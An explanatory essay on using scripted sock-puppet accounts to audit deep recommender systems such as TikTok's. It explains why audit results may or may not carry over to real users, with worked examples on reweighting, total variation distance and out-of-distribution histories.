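# Generalising from scripted-account audits of deep recommender systems to real users

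## Deep recommender systems and audits with scripted accounts

A recommender system selects and ranks items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user of a service. A deep recommender system does this with neural networks trained on records of users' past behaviour. Because outsiders cannot see the records or the networks, researchers, journalists and regulators often test these systems by creating accounts that follow a script and recording what the platform shows them. Researchers call these accounts sock puppets or bots, and the exercise an audit. An audit produces an exact record of what the platform showed the scripted accounts, but whether real users see the same is a question of external validity, which is how far a result extends beyond the accounts, settings and dates that produced it.

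### The Wall Street Journal's test of TikTok

In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a test of TikTok using over a hundred automated accounts, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The article *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that each account had a fake date of birth, an IP address and a set of interests such as yoga, forestry or extreme sports. The newspaper never entered these interests into the app. Its script used them to choose which videos each account would watch. According to 9to5Mac, the program checked each video in the feed for hashtags or images that matched the account's interests, stopped scrolling to watch the matches, and watched some of them again.

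One account, kentucky_96, was programmed with an interest in sadness and depression. TikTok first showed it very popular videos, as it does with every new account. The fifteenth video, less than three minutes in, was a 35-second clip about losing people, and the script played it twice. TikTok showed the next sad video 23 videos later. After about 80 videos and 15 minutes, TikTok was showing the account more clips about relationships, but the script swiped past several of these and stopped at clips about depression and anxiety. From video 224 on, about 36 minutes into the test, 93% of the videos were about sadness or depression.

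The Journal concluded that TikTok needs to know only how long a person lingers over a video to work out what they want (summary reproduced in Price, 2021, *Wall St. Journal Video Investigation*). TikTok itself names four signals: what a user watches, shares, likes and follows. The 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal* describes the scripted accounts as expressing their interests by pausing and rewatching. If they did nothing else, the test shows that lingering is enough to steer a feed, but not that it outweighs likes or follows, because the accounts did not vary those.

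TikTok replied that the bots' behaviour is not representative of real users. 9to5Mac adds that feeds also narrowed quickly for bots with diverse interests. This partly answers the objection, since those accounts had broader tastes than kentucky_96, but they still followed a script. In September 2021 the Journal followed up with dozens of accounts registered as users aged 13 to 15. The International Business Times' *How TikTok’s Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops* reports that the more these accounts lingered on sexually explicit videos, the more such videos appeared. TikTok again answered that the accounts did not behave like a real person. With the dispute unresolved, Senator Amy Klobuchar cited the reporting in a committee hearing, and eight state attorneys general opened an investigation.

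### How a deep recommender orders a feed

Judging TikTok's objection requires knowing how the platform uses behavioural data. Outsiders know less about TikTok's recommender than about other large platforms' recommenders. But an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which draws on the research literature, company documentation and leaked Facebook papers, argues that the platforms' systems are much more alike than different, and their common design is public.

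A recommender system works from a log of each item the platform showed a user and what the user did with it. The log records how many seconds they watched and whether they skipped, liked or shared the item. This sequence of items and actions is the account's history. The Knight essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. The system uses such logs to try to work out how users similar to a given user engaged with posts similar to a given post.

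Early systems answered it with simple co-occurrence ("customers who bought this also bought that"). A contest that Netflix announced in 2006, with 100 million film ratings as data, brought a better idea to prominence, matrix factorisation. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each video and a rating in the few cells where a user has seen a video. The algorithm looks for a short list of numbers for each user, p, and one for each video, q, such that multiplying them position by position and adding up the products comes close to the known ratings:

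rating(user, video) ≈ p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

If the first position happens to stand for "funny" and the second for "informative", a user who likes both (p = 1, 1) gives a video that is both (q = 1, 1) a 2, while a user who likes only funny videos (p = 1, 0) gives it a 1. The algorithm is not given these meanings. It finds numbers that reproduce the filled cells of the table and can then use them to fill in the empty ones.

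Matrix factorisation in this form is too slow for billions of posts that change by the minute, so platforms now commonly use embeddings. An embedding is again a list of numbers, a few hundred or a few thousand long, that represents a user or a post as a point in a space. The distance between a user's point and a post's point roughly indicates how well the post matches the user's tastes. Such a system is called "deep" mainly because a neural network usually learns how to turn behavioural records into these points.

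The system then builds the feed in stages, because it has no time to examine every post for every user. A first model, the candidate generator, cuts the whole stock down to about a few hundred items. It need not be accurate or put them in order. A second model, the ranker, predicts for each remaining item how likely the user is to take each of several actions. The system combines these predictions into one score:

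score(user, item) = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

The probabilities come from the trained model, and people at the company set the weights w. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018 had this form, with an extra adjustment for how close the user was to the person who posted. YouTube ranks by expected watch time; before 2012 it ranked by clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and playing time, and it describes watching to the end as a strong signal in its documentation. After scoring, the system adjusts the feed to vary the posters and topics, and it mixes in unfamiliar material to learn whether the user likes it. TikTok stresses mixing in unfamiliar material more than most platforms do.

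Suppose that TikTok works along these lines, and take the 35-second clip that kentucky_96 played twice. The log records the account, the video, 70 seconds of watch time and one repeat. This entry moves the account's point in the embedding space closer to those of users who also stayed with clips of this kind, so the candidate generator returns a few more of the videos those users watched. Suppose the ranker is comparing another sad clip with a popular dance clip, and the weights are 1 for finishing a video, 2 for replaying it and 4 for liking it (the weights and probabilities here are invented). The model predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.02 for the sad clip, and 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 for the dance clip. The scores are 0.88 and 0.80, so the sad clip goes first. If the company had set the weight for likes at 8, the scores would be 0.96 and 1.00, and the dance clip would go first even though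 the user had done nothing differently.

The log also records whatever the account does next, including swipes past videos about missing an ex. So the feed depends on the history, which depends partly on the feed. The behaviour rule is whatever decides how the account responds to the feed, whether a script, a language model or a person. It is the only part of this loop that a scripted audit replaces.

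The Knight essay argues that recommender systems are also imprecise about individuals, though accurate in the aggregate. It puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and at a little over 5% on TikTok. Auditors should therefore be wary of reading much into the feed of any single account, including kentucky_96.

### Ways to audit a recommender

Audit studies predate recommender systems. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sent testers to landlords to detect racial discrimination, and later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. In one well-known résumé study, white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms and described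 five designs. They thought one of these, reading the platform's code, was unlikely to work even if companies agreed to it, because what the code does depends on the data it processes. The table covers the other four designs and the experiments that platforms run on their own users.

| Method | What researchers observe | What researchers control | Whose behaviour makes the history |
|---|---|---|---|
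| Scripted accounts | Everything the platform shows each account | Account details and the behaviour rule | A program's |
| Scraping | Answers to automated requests | The requests | Usually nobody's |
| Data from users | What real users saw and did | Little beyond whom they invite | The users' own |
| Hired or volunteer testers | Results that the testers save | The tasks | People's, under instruction |
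| Platform-run experiments | Feeds and reactions of large groups | Which users get which ranking | The users' own |

Scraping suits public pages. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 micro-genres of film by requesting Netflix addresses one after another, but such requests carry no viewing history, which mostly determines what a personalised feed shows. Users can supply real histories, because European data protection law has since 2018 obliged most online services to let people download their own data, which they can then pass on to researchers. However, if these data show that sad users see sad videos, the feed may have influenced their mood or responded to it. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't. Sandvig and colleagues considered hired testers the most promising option, partly for legal reasons, since platforms forbid automated use and US computer-crime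 law might have covered it.

Platform-run experiments avoid most of these problems because the company can randomly assign real users to different rankings. Twitter did this with several million users and reported in 2021 that its ranking algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied, the exception being Germany. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) cites this as an example of companies often carrying out the best audits, but adds that few companies are credible enough for others to take their results seriously. Outside researchers also cannot have such an experiment run whenever they want one.

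That leaves scripted accounts as the method that gives outsiders the most control. They can also be used to study things volunteers would be reluctant to explore, such as what a platform shows someone who seems to be poor or ill. The table's last column gives the drawback. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a monograph also called *Auditing Algorithms*, make the general point that audits study the system, whereas companies' A/B tests study the user's response. Auditors mostly measure raw output and rely on theory to infer what it means for users. The Journal measured a feed that was 93% gloomy and relied on the theory that a sad teenager would get a similar one.

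### A scripted audit in three steps

The researchers first train the accounts, which here means giving each account a history, not training the platform's model. They create accounts that are as alike as possible except in one respect, and let each act by its rule until the platform has some behaviour to base its recommendations on. In *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), the researchers seeded some accounts with Republican content and others with Democratic content, in three US states.

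Next they collect what the platform recommends. The 2024 accounts viewed 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November, and the researchers labelled these for political and partisan content. Such labels are used to calculate the outcome, the quantity that the audit measures, such as the share of recommendations that favour the account's own party.

Republican-seeded accounts received 11.8% more party-aligned recommendations than Democratic-seeded ones, and Democratic-seeded accounts saw on average 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. The gap appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. This is good evidence that the system responded unequally to the two kinds of seeded history. But the comparison doesn't show how many Republican or Democratic voters have histories like these, so it gives no estimate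 of the gap across the electorate.

Each step of an audit with scripted accounts can go wrong for reasons unrelated to voters. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig, in *Why do we need to be bots?*, tried to find out whether Facebook was showing followers of a German regional television station mostly crime stories. They set up 30 accounts by hand, all following only that station, and had software log in daily, scroll and save the posts. After one day the supposedly identical accounts were getting different selections, and after three days no two feeds contained the same set of posts. Facebook began to ban the accounts on the fourth day, and none remained after ten days.

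If identical accounts drift apart by themselves, a difference between one Republican and one Democratic account doesn't prove that partisanship caused it. Any comparison between groups therefore needs many accounts of each kind, so that the auditor can see how large the drift is. AlgorithmWatch points out that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice, because the system draws on past activity and on other users' reactions. A platform that can recognise and ban scripted accounts could also treat them differently without removing them, and the auditor might never notice. Bots are also far easier to run in a desktop browser than in a phone app, while most people use the app, and the two may not get the same recommendations.

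### Familiar and unfamiliar histories

Even if the accounts survive, the groups are large and the platform treats them like any other accounts, the model may handle their histories poorly. Engineers train the neural network on a great many past histories, nearly all of them left by people. The mix of histories in those data, including how common each kind is, is the training distribution. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in it. The history of an account that watches every video tagged #depression to the end, skips everything else within a second and keeps this up indefinitely might be such an input. The model will still return a score for every candidate, but its training data contained few or no examples of what people with such a history do next, and neural networks do not always extrapolate sensibly.

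A cold start occurs when an account has little or no history, so the system has to fall back on language, location, age and what is popular. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that TikTok then moves quickly to behaviour, starting with implicit signals such as viewing time, whereas other services first ask new users whom they want to follow. Every real user has passed through a cold start, so the training data contain plenty of short histories. A new scripted account may therefore resemble the training data in its first minutes and diverge from them the longer it follows its rule. But most people on a platform at any moment are not new, and a 36-minute test provides little evidence about someone with four years of viewing history.

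The later evidence on the Journal's finding is mixed. AlgorithmWatch reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment in December 2021 and found no rabbit hole. This does not show that TikTok's reply was right, because the second test also used scripts instead of real users, and the two tests may have differed in country, date or rule. The Washington Post instead analysed viewing histories shared by nearly 900 US users. According to FlowingData, it found mental health content "stickier" than many other topics, meaning that watching one such video more easily led to others, which were then harder to get rid of. This agrees with the Journal's result and comes from real users, though only from those who chose to share their data.

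TikTok can fill a feed with sad videos for an account that watches little else, and real users seem to experience some of the same effect. Estimating how many of them ever get a feed like kentucky_96's requires different evidence. Real viewers who stop at a sad clip may laugh at the next one, put the phone away and come back the next day in another mood, so it is unclear what, if anything, the scripted result shows about the feeds they will see.

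## When a result from scripted accounts carries over to real users

TikTok's objection to the Journal's bots applies to almost any script, and how much it matters depends on what the auditor claims.

### Existence, response and prevalence

An existence claim is a claim that the system can produce a given output for some input. One account can establish such a claim, however oddly the account behaves, as long as the auditor recorded the feed correctly. The account kentucky_96 showed that a recommender can produce a feed that is 93% about sadness or depression. If a company says its recommender never does something, one account where it does is enough to refute the company's claim.

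An existence claim is much harder to refute than to prove. The input to a personalised system includes a user's whole history, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are far too many possible histories to try them all. The Finnish researchers who found no rabbit hole on TikTok in December 2021 could report only that their own accounts had not fallen into one. Existence claims can also be too easy to confirm. *Unjustified Generalization* (Inbar, 2020) cites the psychologist William McGuire's remark that a researcher with enough stubbornness and resources will eventually find a setting that confirms any relationship one can express. If an auditor runs a thousand different scripts and publishes the worst feed, readers need the results of the other 999 to judge how easily such a feed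 arises.

A response claim is a claim that changing one input, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. It takes two groups of accounts that differ only in that input, with enough accounts in each to tell a real difference from the drift between identical accounts. Morosini and colleagues define the response as a difference between two averages:

response = E[Y | signal s₁, rule π] − E[Y | signal s₀, rule π]

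Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, and E is its expected value, the average over very many accounts. The signal is what the platform can see or infer about the user, for instance an age of 55 (s₁) or 25 (s₀). The behaviour rule π is the same on both sides. According to the paper, existing audits usually compare accounts that differ in both signal and behaviour, as when the "older" account also has different interests, so nobody can tell which difference the platform responded to. Kaplan and colleagues make their TikTok accounts comparable by cloning them from the same initial run, so that they can compare the app's feed controls on the copies.

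Accounts that follow the same rule can still build up different histories. If the platform shows the 55-year-old different posts, the same rule will produce different likes, which change the posts that follow. The response includes these knock-on effects, so it is specific to accounts that follow the rule π and may differ under another rule.

A prevalence claim says how often or how strongly something happens to real users. To support one, an auditor needs scripted accounts with histories like those of real users, in roughly the right proportions, or data on real users that can be used to correct the proportions. TikTok's objection is strongest against claims of this kind.

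### The case for unrealistic inputs

Realism can make a study less useful when its purpose is not to measure prevalence. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Simulation as Experiment* for simulation studies, in which both the recommender and its users are computer models. They contrast two older models. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working physical model of San Francisco Bay, with pumps calibrated to measurements from the bay, to find out whether a dam would make the city's water supply more stable. The model had to resemble the bay because the engineers wanted to know what would happen there. It suggested that the dam would not help and would do disastrous ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, by contrast, leaves out almost everything about a real city. Its agents have a single preference about their neighbours, and this alone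 sorts them into separate areas. Adding house prices and school districts would make the model more lifelike, but a reader could no longer be sure which factor caused the sorting.

In a scripted audit the platform is real and only the users are artificial, so the argument applies only to the users. If the Journal had used people who also liked, searched and followed, it could not have separated the effect of lingering from the effects of those actions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, similarly argues that automated accounts let researchers study the algorithm's baseline without users' own activity obscuring the results.

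Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that imitating real life can even make a test less informative. Suppose you want to know whether a road is wet because it rained or because somebody washed it. The streets of a nearby town are a lot like the road, but if they are wet too, they could also have been rained on or washed. The leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are better evidence, even though they are nothing like a road, because people rarely wash treetops. Similarly, a feed full of sad videos may mean that TikTok follows lingering, or just that sad videos are popular that week. Results from an account that lingers on popular clips fit both explanations, but an auditor can distinguish them with an account that lingers only on forestry, one of the interests the Journal programmed.

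These arguments support claims about what a recommender can do and what it responds to. The psychologist Mook, whose 1983 defence of artificial experiments Chow builds on, wrote that artificial findings "show what can occur, even if it rarely does". Prevalence claims are about how often something occurs. Inbar describes how social psychologists lost sight of this difference in research on stereotype threat, the idea that people from negatively stereotyped groups do worse in tests because they are anxious about confirming the stereotype. Hundreds of laboratory experiments supported the idea, but he argues that even if the effect replicated every time, that would not show how much of the actual gap in test scores it causes. He cites a field study in which asking for demographic details after the test instead of before it did not reduce the gap, and a meta-analysis in which the effects seemed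 to shrink as the studies came to resemble real high-stakes tests.

Winecoff and colleagues apply the same limit to simulations, which must reproduce the relevant real-world conditions to support inferences about real-world processes. For a claim about how common something is in a feed, those conditions include users' histories.

### How far apart the two averages can be

Let h stand for a complete history, and let g(h) be the outcome for that history, a number between 0 and 1 such as the share of harmful videos. Let S(h) be the probability that a scripted account ends up with the history h, and U(h) the probability that a real user does. Then

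audit average = Σ S(h) × g(h)

user average = Σ U(h) × g(h)

where Σ means adding up over all possible histories. The two lines differ only in the distribution of histories.

Using the same g in both lines is an assumption, and small differences in g can matter. Winecoff and colleagues found this when replicating a simulation of whether recommenders make users' behaviour more alike. The original study paired each user with the one whose preferences were most similar according to the algorithm, and measured how far their choices overlapped. The replication at first paired users by their true preferences, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. Under the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but under pairing by true preferences, two of the algorithms made them less alike than the ideal one would. An auditor who counts the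 harmful videos shown to scripts, and compares this with a survey in which users report harmful videos they remember, has changed g as well as the accounts.

Suppose that g really is the same. Subtracting one line from the other gives

user average − audit average = Σ [U(h) − S(h)] × g(h)

D is the sum of U(h) − S(h) over the histories that are more common among users than among scripts. Because U and S each add up to 1, S(h) − U(h) also adds up to D over the remaining histories. Since g(h) lies between 0 and 1, the histories that are more common among users contribute between 0 and D to the user average minus the script average, and the others contribute between −D and 0. The two averages therefore differ by at most D.

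Statisticians call D the total variation distance. It is the smallest share of the scripted accounts' histories that one would have to replace to match the users' mix. If D is 0.08 and the audit finds 5% harmful videos, the user average is at most 13%. No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the outcome, because g might be 1 on all the histories that users have more often and 0 on the rest. For a response claim, the auditor compares two averages, each with its own distance, and in the worst case the two errors add up.

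Audits in which every account pursues a single topic can come close to the worst case. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, gave each simulated user one interest. It acknowledges that real adolescents typically have several overlapping interests, and that new accounts may not show how the system treats people with a longer history. It still describes its findings as generalisable to other topics and locations. That may be right, but findings that apply across topics and locations may still not apply to accounts with more than one interest.

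An example with invented numbers shows how little such an audit can say about the average user. All the scripts binge on one topic, and 30% of the videos they see are harmful. Among real users, 2% behave like this. Assume, generously, that these users get just what the scripts get. D is then 0.98, and the bound allows any user average from 0 to 100%. Using the 2% directly helps only a little. The bingeing users contribute 0.02 × 30% = 0.6% to the average, while the other 98% of users might see no harmful videos or nothing else:

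lowest: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.6%

highest: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 100% = 98.6%

Nobody would believe the upper figure, but the reasons to reject it come from outside the audit. Running a hundred times as many scripts of the same kind would make the 30% more precise but would not narrow the rest of the range.

What does help is a second script that behaves like the other 98% of users. If its accounts see 1% harmful videos, and if the users it stands for see the same, the user average is

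0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second script. A ten-percentage-point error in the figure for bingeing users changes the average by 0.2 points, while a one-point error in the figure for everybody else changes it by almost a full point. An auditor who wants to estimate prevalence should therefore put most of the effort into imitating ordinary behaviour.

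The 1.58% is an average over users, and the 2% who binge account for 38% of it. If they watch five times as many videos as other users, about 3.7% of all views on the platform are of harmful videos. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting prevalence should specify whether they mean the average over users or the share of all views.

### Reweighting and its conditions

The last calculation weighted results from scripted accounts by the proportions found among users. Whether this is legitimate is a standard question in the theory of external validity. *Transporting*, an introduction for epidemiologists, distinguishes generalisability, which concerns the wider population that a study sampled from, from transportability, which concerns a population partly or wholly distinct from it. Auditors create scripted accounts rather than sampling them from users, so applying the results to users is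 a problem of transportability. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) gives the example of biologists who experiment on animals to learn about humans. It treats transportability separately from confounding and biased sample selection, which are the usual problems with data that users donate.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature mostly lists threats to external validity, because citing a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". TikTok's reply to the Journal raised a threat in this sense. A researcher can instead state a licensing assumption, which is a condition under which the result would carry over, and then ask whether it is true.

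Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of people aged z in New York)

where the sum runs over ages. Demographers have made corrections of this kind for a century. To apply the formula to an audit, replace Los Angeles with the scripted accounts, New York with the users, and age with the type of history, bingeing or mixed.

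The correction has two main conditions, both of which recur in the table of methods in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of studies that use these techniques. In an audit, exchangeability means that scripted accounts and real users of the same type get the same outcome on average. Positivity, or overlap, means that every kind of history found among real users also occurs among the tested accounts. If the auditor ran no mixed accounts, there are no mixed-account results to weight up, and the estimate could again lie anywhere from 0.6% to 98.6%.

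Exchangeability can fail even if the types look sensible. In a variant of the example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that nobody recorded age and that the researchers use language skills as a stand-in. If New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, people with equal skills in the two cities differ in age, and the effect at a given skill level no longer carries over. "Watches many videos tagged #depression" could be a similar stand-in. A script and a teenager may watch the same number of these videos but differ in everything else the platform logs, such as searches, comments and the time of day.

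For response claims, the variable used for weighting may lie between the cause and the outcome, like a biological marker that a drug changes and that in turn affects the disease. The right weights are then the proportions that would exist under the treatment. In an audit, whether somebody's history counts as bingeing depends partly on what the feed offered. Researchers estimating what would happen to users with personalisation switched off can't use the 2% measured with it switched on, because some of that 2% may binge only because the feed keeps supplying the topic. Weighting by something fixed in advance, such as age or the behaviour rule itself, is safer.

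Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing causal diagrams and adding a square wherever the two populations may differ. A variable without a square is assumed to work the same way in both. The diagram for a scripted audit would have a square pointing at behaviour but none at the platform's rule for choosing items, on the assumption that the same recommender serves everyone. If the platform treats bots differently, or if its browser and app versions differ, that rule would need a square too. Each added square makes the transfer harder to justify, and if every variable has one, the audit provides no information about real users.

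Even when the conditions hold, reweighting has a cost. Suppose that the auditor ran 900 bingeing accounts and 100 mixed ones. The plain average over all 1,000 is 27.1%, about 17 times the user average. To correct it, the auditor gives each account a weight equal to the users' share of its type divided by the accounts' share. This is 0.02 / 0.9 ≈ 0.022 for a bingeing account and 0.98 / 0.1 = 9.8 for a mixed one. The weighted average is 1.58%, as it should be, but it now rests almost entirely on the 100 mixed accounts. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

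(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.022² + 100 × 9.8²) ≈ 104

The 1,000 accounts therefore give an estimate about as precise as 104 accounts in the users' own proportions would. Using 20 bingeing and 980 mixed accounts would have avoided this loss of precision, but 20 accounts are few for studying bingeing, which was presumably the purpose of the audit. The best mix of accounts for a response claim is often a poor one for a prevalence claim.

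The weights may not matter if the auditor needs only the direction of an effect. If a stated age of 55 raises the share of harmful videos for every type of account, and the types cover all users, then it also raises the average over users, because a weighted average of positive numbers is positive. But if the effect is positive for some types and negative for others, the direction of the average depends on the weights. With an effect of +10 points for bingeing accounts, weighted 0.02, and −1 point for mixed accounts, weighted 0.98, the average over users is 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.78 points. An audit that used only bingeing accounts would get the direction wrong.

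Morosini and colleagues argue that biases in the simulated behaviour cancel when they compare accounts that follow the same rule. They are right that this protects the comparison, since a quirk shared by both groups can't be mistaken for a response to age. But the response could still differ in size or direction for people without the quirk. They report that on X the same change of signal could increase a kind of content for some simulated users and reduce it for others.

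### What feedback does to the weights

Two types of history are a convenience. In a real audit the history grows one step at a time, as the feed and the account's actions influence each other. Morosini and colleagues describe this loop with an unknown platform rule and a known behaviour rule, and from their description one can work out the probability of a whole history. Let A₁ be the probability that the platform shows the first item, and u₁ the probability that a user responds to it with the first action in the history. Let s₁ be the probability that the script responds in that way, and number the later steps accordingly, with each probability depending on what came before. Then

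U(h) = A₁u₁ × A₂u₂ × … × Aₙuₙ

S(h) = A₁s₁ × A₂s₂ × … × Aₙsₙ

U(h) / S(h) = (u₁/s₁) × (u₂/s₂) × … × (uₙ/sₙ)

The ratio in the last line is the weight that a scripted account with the history h should get. The platform's rule cancels out of this ratio, so an auditor with good enough data on how people respond to the videos they see could reweight complete histories without knowing how TikTok's model works. The rule cancels only if the platform applies the same one to scripted and real users' accounts, and both give the platform the same age, location and other signals.

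Precision falls because the ratios multiply across steps. Suppose a script watches each video to the end with a probability of 50%, and a user does so with a probability of about 66%. The ratio u/s is 1.32 for a finished video and 0.68 for an abandoned one. Averaged over the script's behaviour, the ratio is 1 and its square, the second moment, is 1.1. The effective sample size is roughly the number of accounts divided by the second moment of the weights, so a larger second moment means less precision. If the steps are independent, the second moment of the product of the ratios is 1.1 raised to the power of the number of steps.

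| Videos watched | Second moment of the weights | Accounts needed to be worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 260 |
| 50 | 117 | 11,700 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 1.4 million |
| 224 | 1.9 billion | 190 billion |

The last row marks the point at which kentucky_96's feed had turned gloomy. Long before that, a few accounts with very large weights would determine the result. The true figures could be higher or lower, because real viewers' choices are not independent. But the growth comes from multiplying across steps, so even a modest difference at each step is enough to produce it.

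That script chose at random, but many scripts are deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same video in the same way. If such a script finishes every sad clip and skips everything else, then s is 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. A person who skips a single sad clip has a history that the script can never produce, so computing its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose a person agrees with the script 95% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that they agree for 100 videos in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so more than 99% of such people's histories are ones the script could never produce, and the total variation distance between their histories and the script's is 0.994. For 224 videos, the chance of full agreement is about 1 in 100,000.

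An auditor can restore overlap by having the script choose each possible action with some probability, but this has the drawback shown in the table. Alternatively, the auditor can record real people's histories and have accounts replay them, which avoids inventing a behaviour rule.

These calculations treat two histories as different if they differ in one skipped video, although the feeds that follow may be nearly identical. They are therefore too pessimistic if the platform responds only to broad features of a history. In that case the auditor can return to a few coarse types, such as bingeing and mixed, and a script need only match the users of its type on the features that affect the feed. But someone has to find out which features those are, and whether the recommender gives similar feeds to similar histories. Whether it does depends on the neural network, which may do so for the histories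 that people commonly leave but not for the ones that scripts leave.

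## How deep recommenders behave on unfamiliar inputs

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) present evidence against what they describe as the prevailing belief in machine learning, roughly that deep models are unpredictable far from their training data. A critic of scripted audits can use this kind of belief to argue that what a platform shows a script reveals little about people. A feed can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar inputs, and these call for different remedies.

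### Serving, retraining and extrapolation

A trained network computes the same scores, apart from rounding, whenever it receives the same history, candidate videos and settings. When two identical accounts get different feeds at the same moment, the cause is usually how the platform serves its recommendations. It may insert unfamiliar videos at random, assign the accounts to different A/B tests, or draw their candidates from copies of the catalogue that are slightly out of sync. Once the accounts have been shown different videos, their histories differ, and so do the network's inputs. This may explain why the feeds of the 30 German Facebook accounts diverged within a day. Running more accounts averages out this randomness.

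Platforms retrain their models as new logs come in, so the same script can get one feed in March and another in June. Running more accounts in March won't reveal that change. The auditor has to run the script again in June, and even then can't easily tell whether a difference comes from a new model or a new supply of videos.

Extrapolation means computing an output for an input that lies outside the range of the training data or is of a different kind. It involves no randomness, so a hundred copies of a script might all end up with a feed that is 93% sad, while people with ordinary histories get something different. An auditor therefore can't rule out an extrapolation problem by showing that a result is repeatable, or treat drift between identical accounts as evidence of one.

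### A scripted history inside the model

The account in the earlier example finishes every #depression video and swipes past everything else after one second. Suppose the recommender turns its history after 200 videos into a point in an embedding space, and a ranker scores candidate videos using that point and some other facts about the account.

Thousands of people have watched each video the scripted account finishes, so the model has learned a reliable set of numbers for each one, but the combination is rare. Suppose, for simplicity, that sad clips are at (1, 0) and dance clips at (0, 1), and that the model places an account at the average of the videos it finished. Someone who finishes three sad clips for every seven dance clips is at (0.3, 0.7). The scripted account finishes only sad clips, so it is at (1, 0), where there are few people.

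An average like this ignores order and timing, so the script is represented by the same point as a devoted human fan of sad clips. A sequential model also receives the script's strict alternation between full views and one-second swipes. No fan produces that pattern, so a history that is ordinary for the averaging model can be very unusual for the sequential one.

A script's watch times alone can be unfamiliar to the recommender because they are more regular than a person's. People give up on a clip after 40% of it, or let it loop while they answer a message. Suppose the ranker has an input for how much an account's watch times vary within its favourite topic, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across users (these numbers are invented). The script's value is 0, because it always watches such clips in full. Engineers usually rescale inputs by subtracting the average and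 dividing by the standard deviation, so the network receives −5, while nearly all its training examples lay between −2 and 2. The regularity does no harm if none of the recommender's inputs reflect it.

A network needs a number for every input, including searches, comments, contacts and followed accounts, even when a new account has no data for them. Engineers commonly fill these gaps with zero, the average over all users, or a separate "unknown" value whose effect the network learns in training. If the input is the number of days since the last search, for example, a zero makes the account look as if it had searched today, while the average makes it look typical. An "unknown" value makes it look like the accounts that had the same gap in the training data, many of which were new.

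Like a short history, these default values are normal in a script's first minutes. Most people gradually replace them by searching, following and commenting, but a script that only watches never does. After 5,000 videos, it has a long history but still has a newcomer's defaults. The training data contain many examples of each, but fewer of the two together. The ranker might keep favouring popular videos, as it does for newcomers, or it might rely on the history, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

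Because both groups of scripts share the defaults, the defaults can't cause a difference between the groups, but they can change its size. For example, if stated age strongly affects the ranking until an account follows other people, and has little effect afterwards, scripts that follow nobody will show a larger effect of age than most users experience.

### Models that agree on people and disagree on scripts

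If a history is unlike anything in the training data, the model's response to it may depend on chance details of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, the examples from the same source that engineers set aside for testing.

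A toy example shows what this could mean for an audit. Let x be the political share of an account's history, and suppose that two models score the next political video as follows:

model A: score = x

model B: score = x + 5 × max(0, x − 0.8)

Suppose two models score political videos using x, the political share of a user's history. Model A gives a score of x, and model B adds 5 × (x − 0.8) when x is above 0.8. If no user in the data goes above 80%, no test on those data can tell the models apart. A script that watches only politics has x = 1, so a political video scores 1 under model A and 2 under model B. If a dance clip scores 1.5 for this account, it ranks above the political video under model A and below it under model B. An auditor would conclude that the platform moderates one-sided viewing under model A and reinforces it under model B. Both conclusions would be right about the script,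 but a political video scores 0.6 under either model for a user with a 60% political history.

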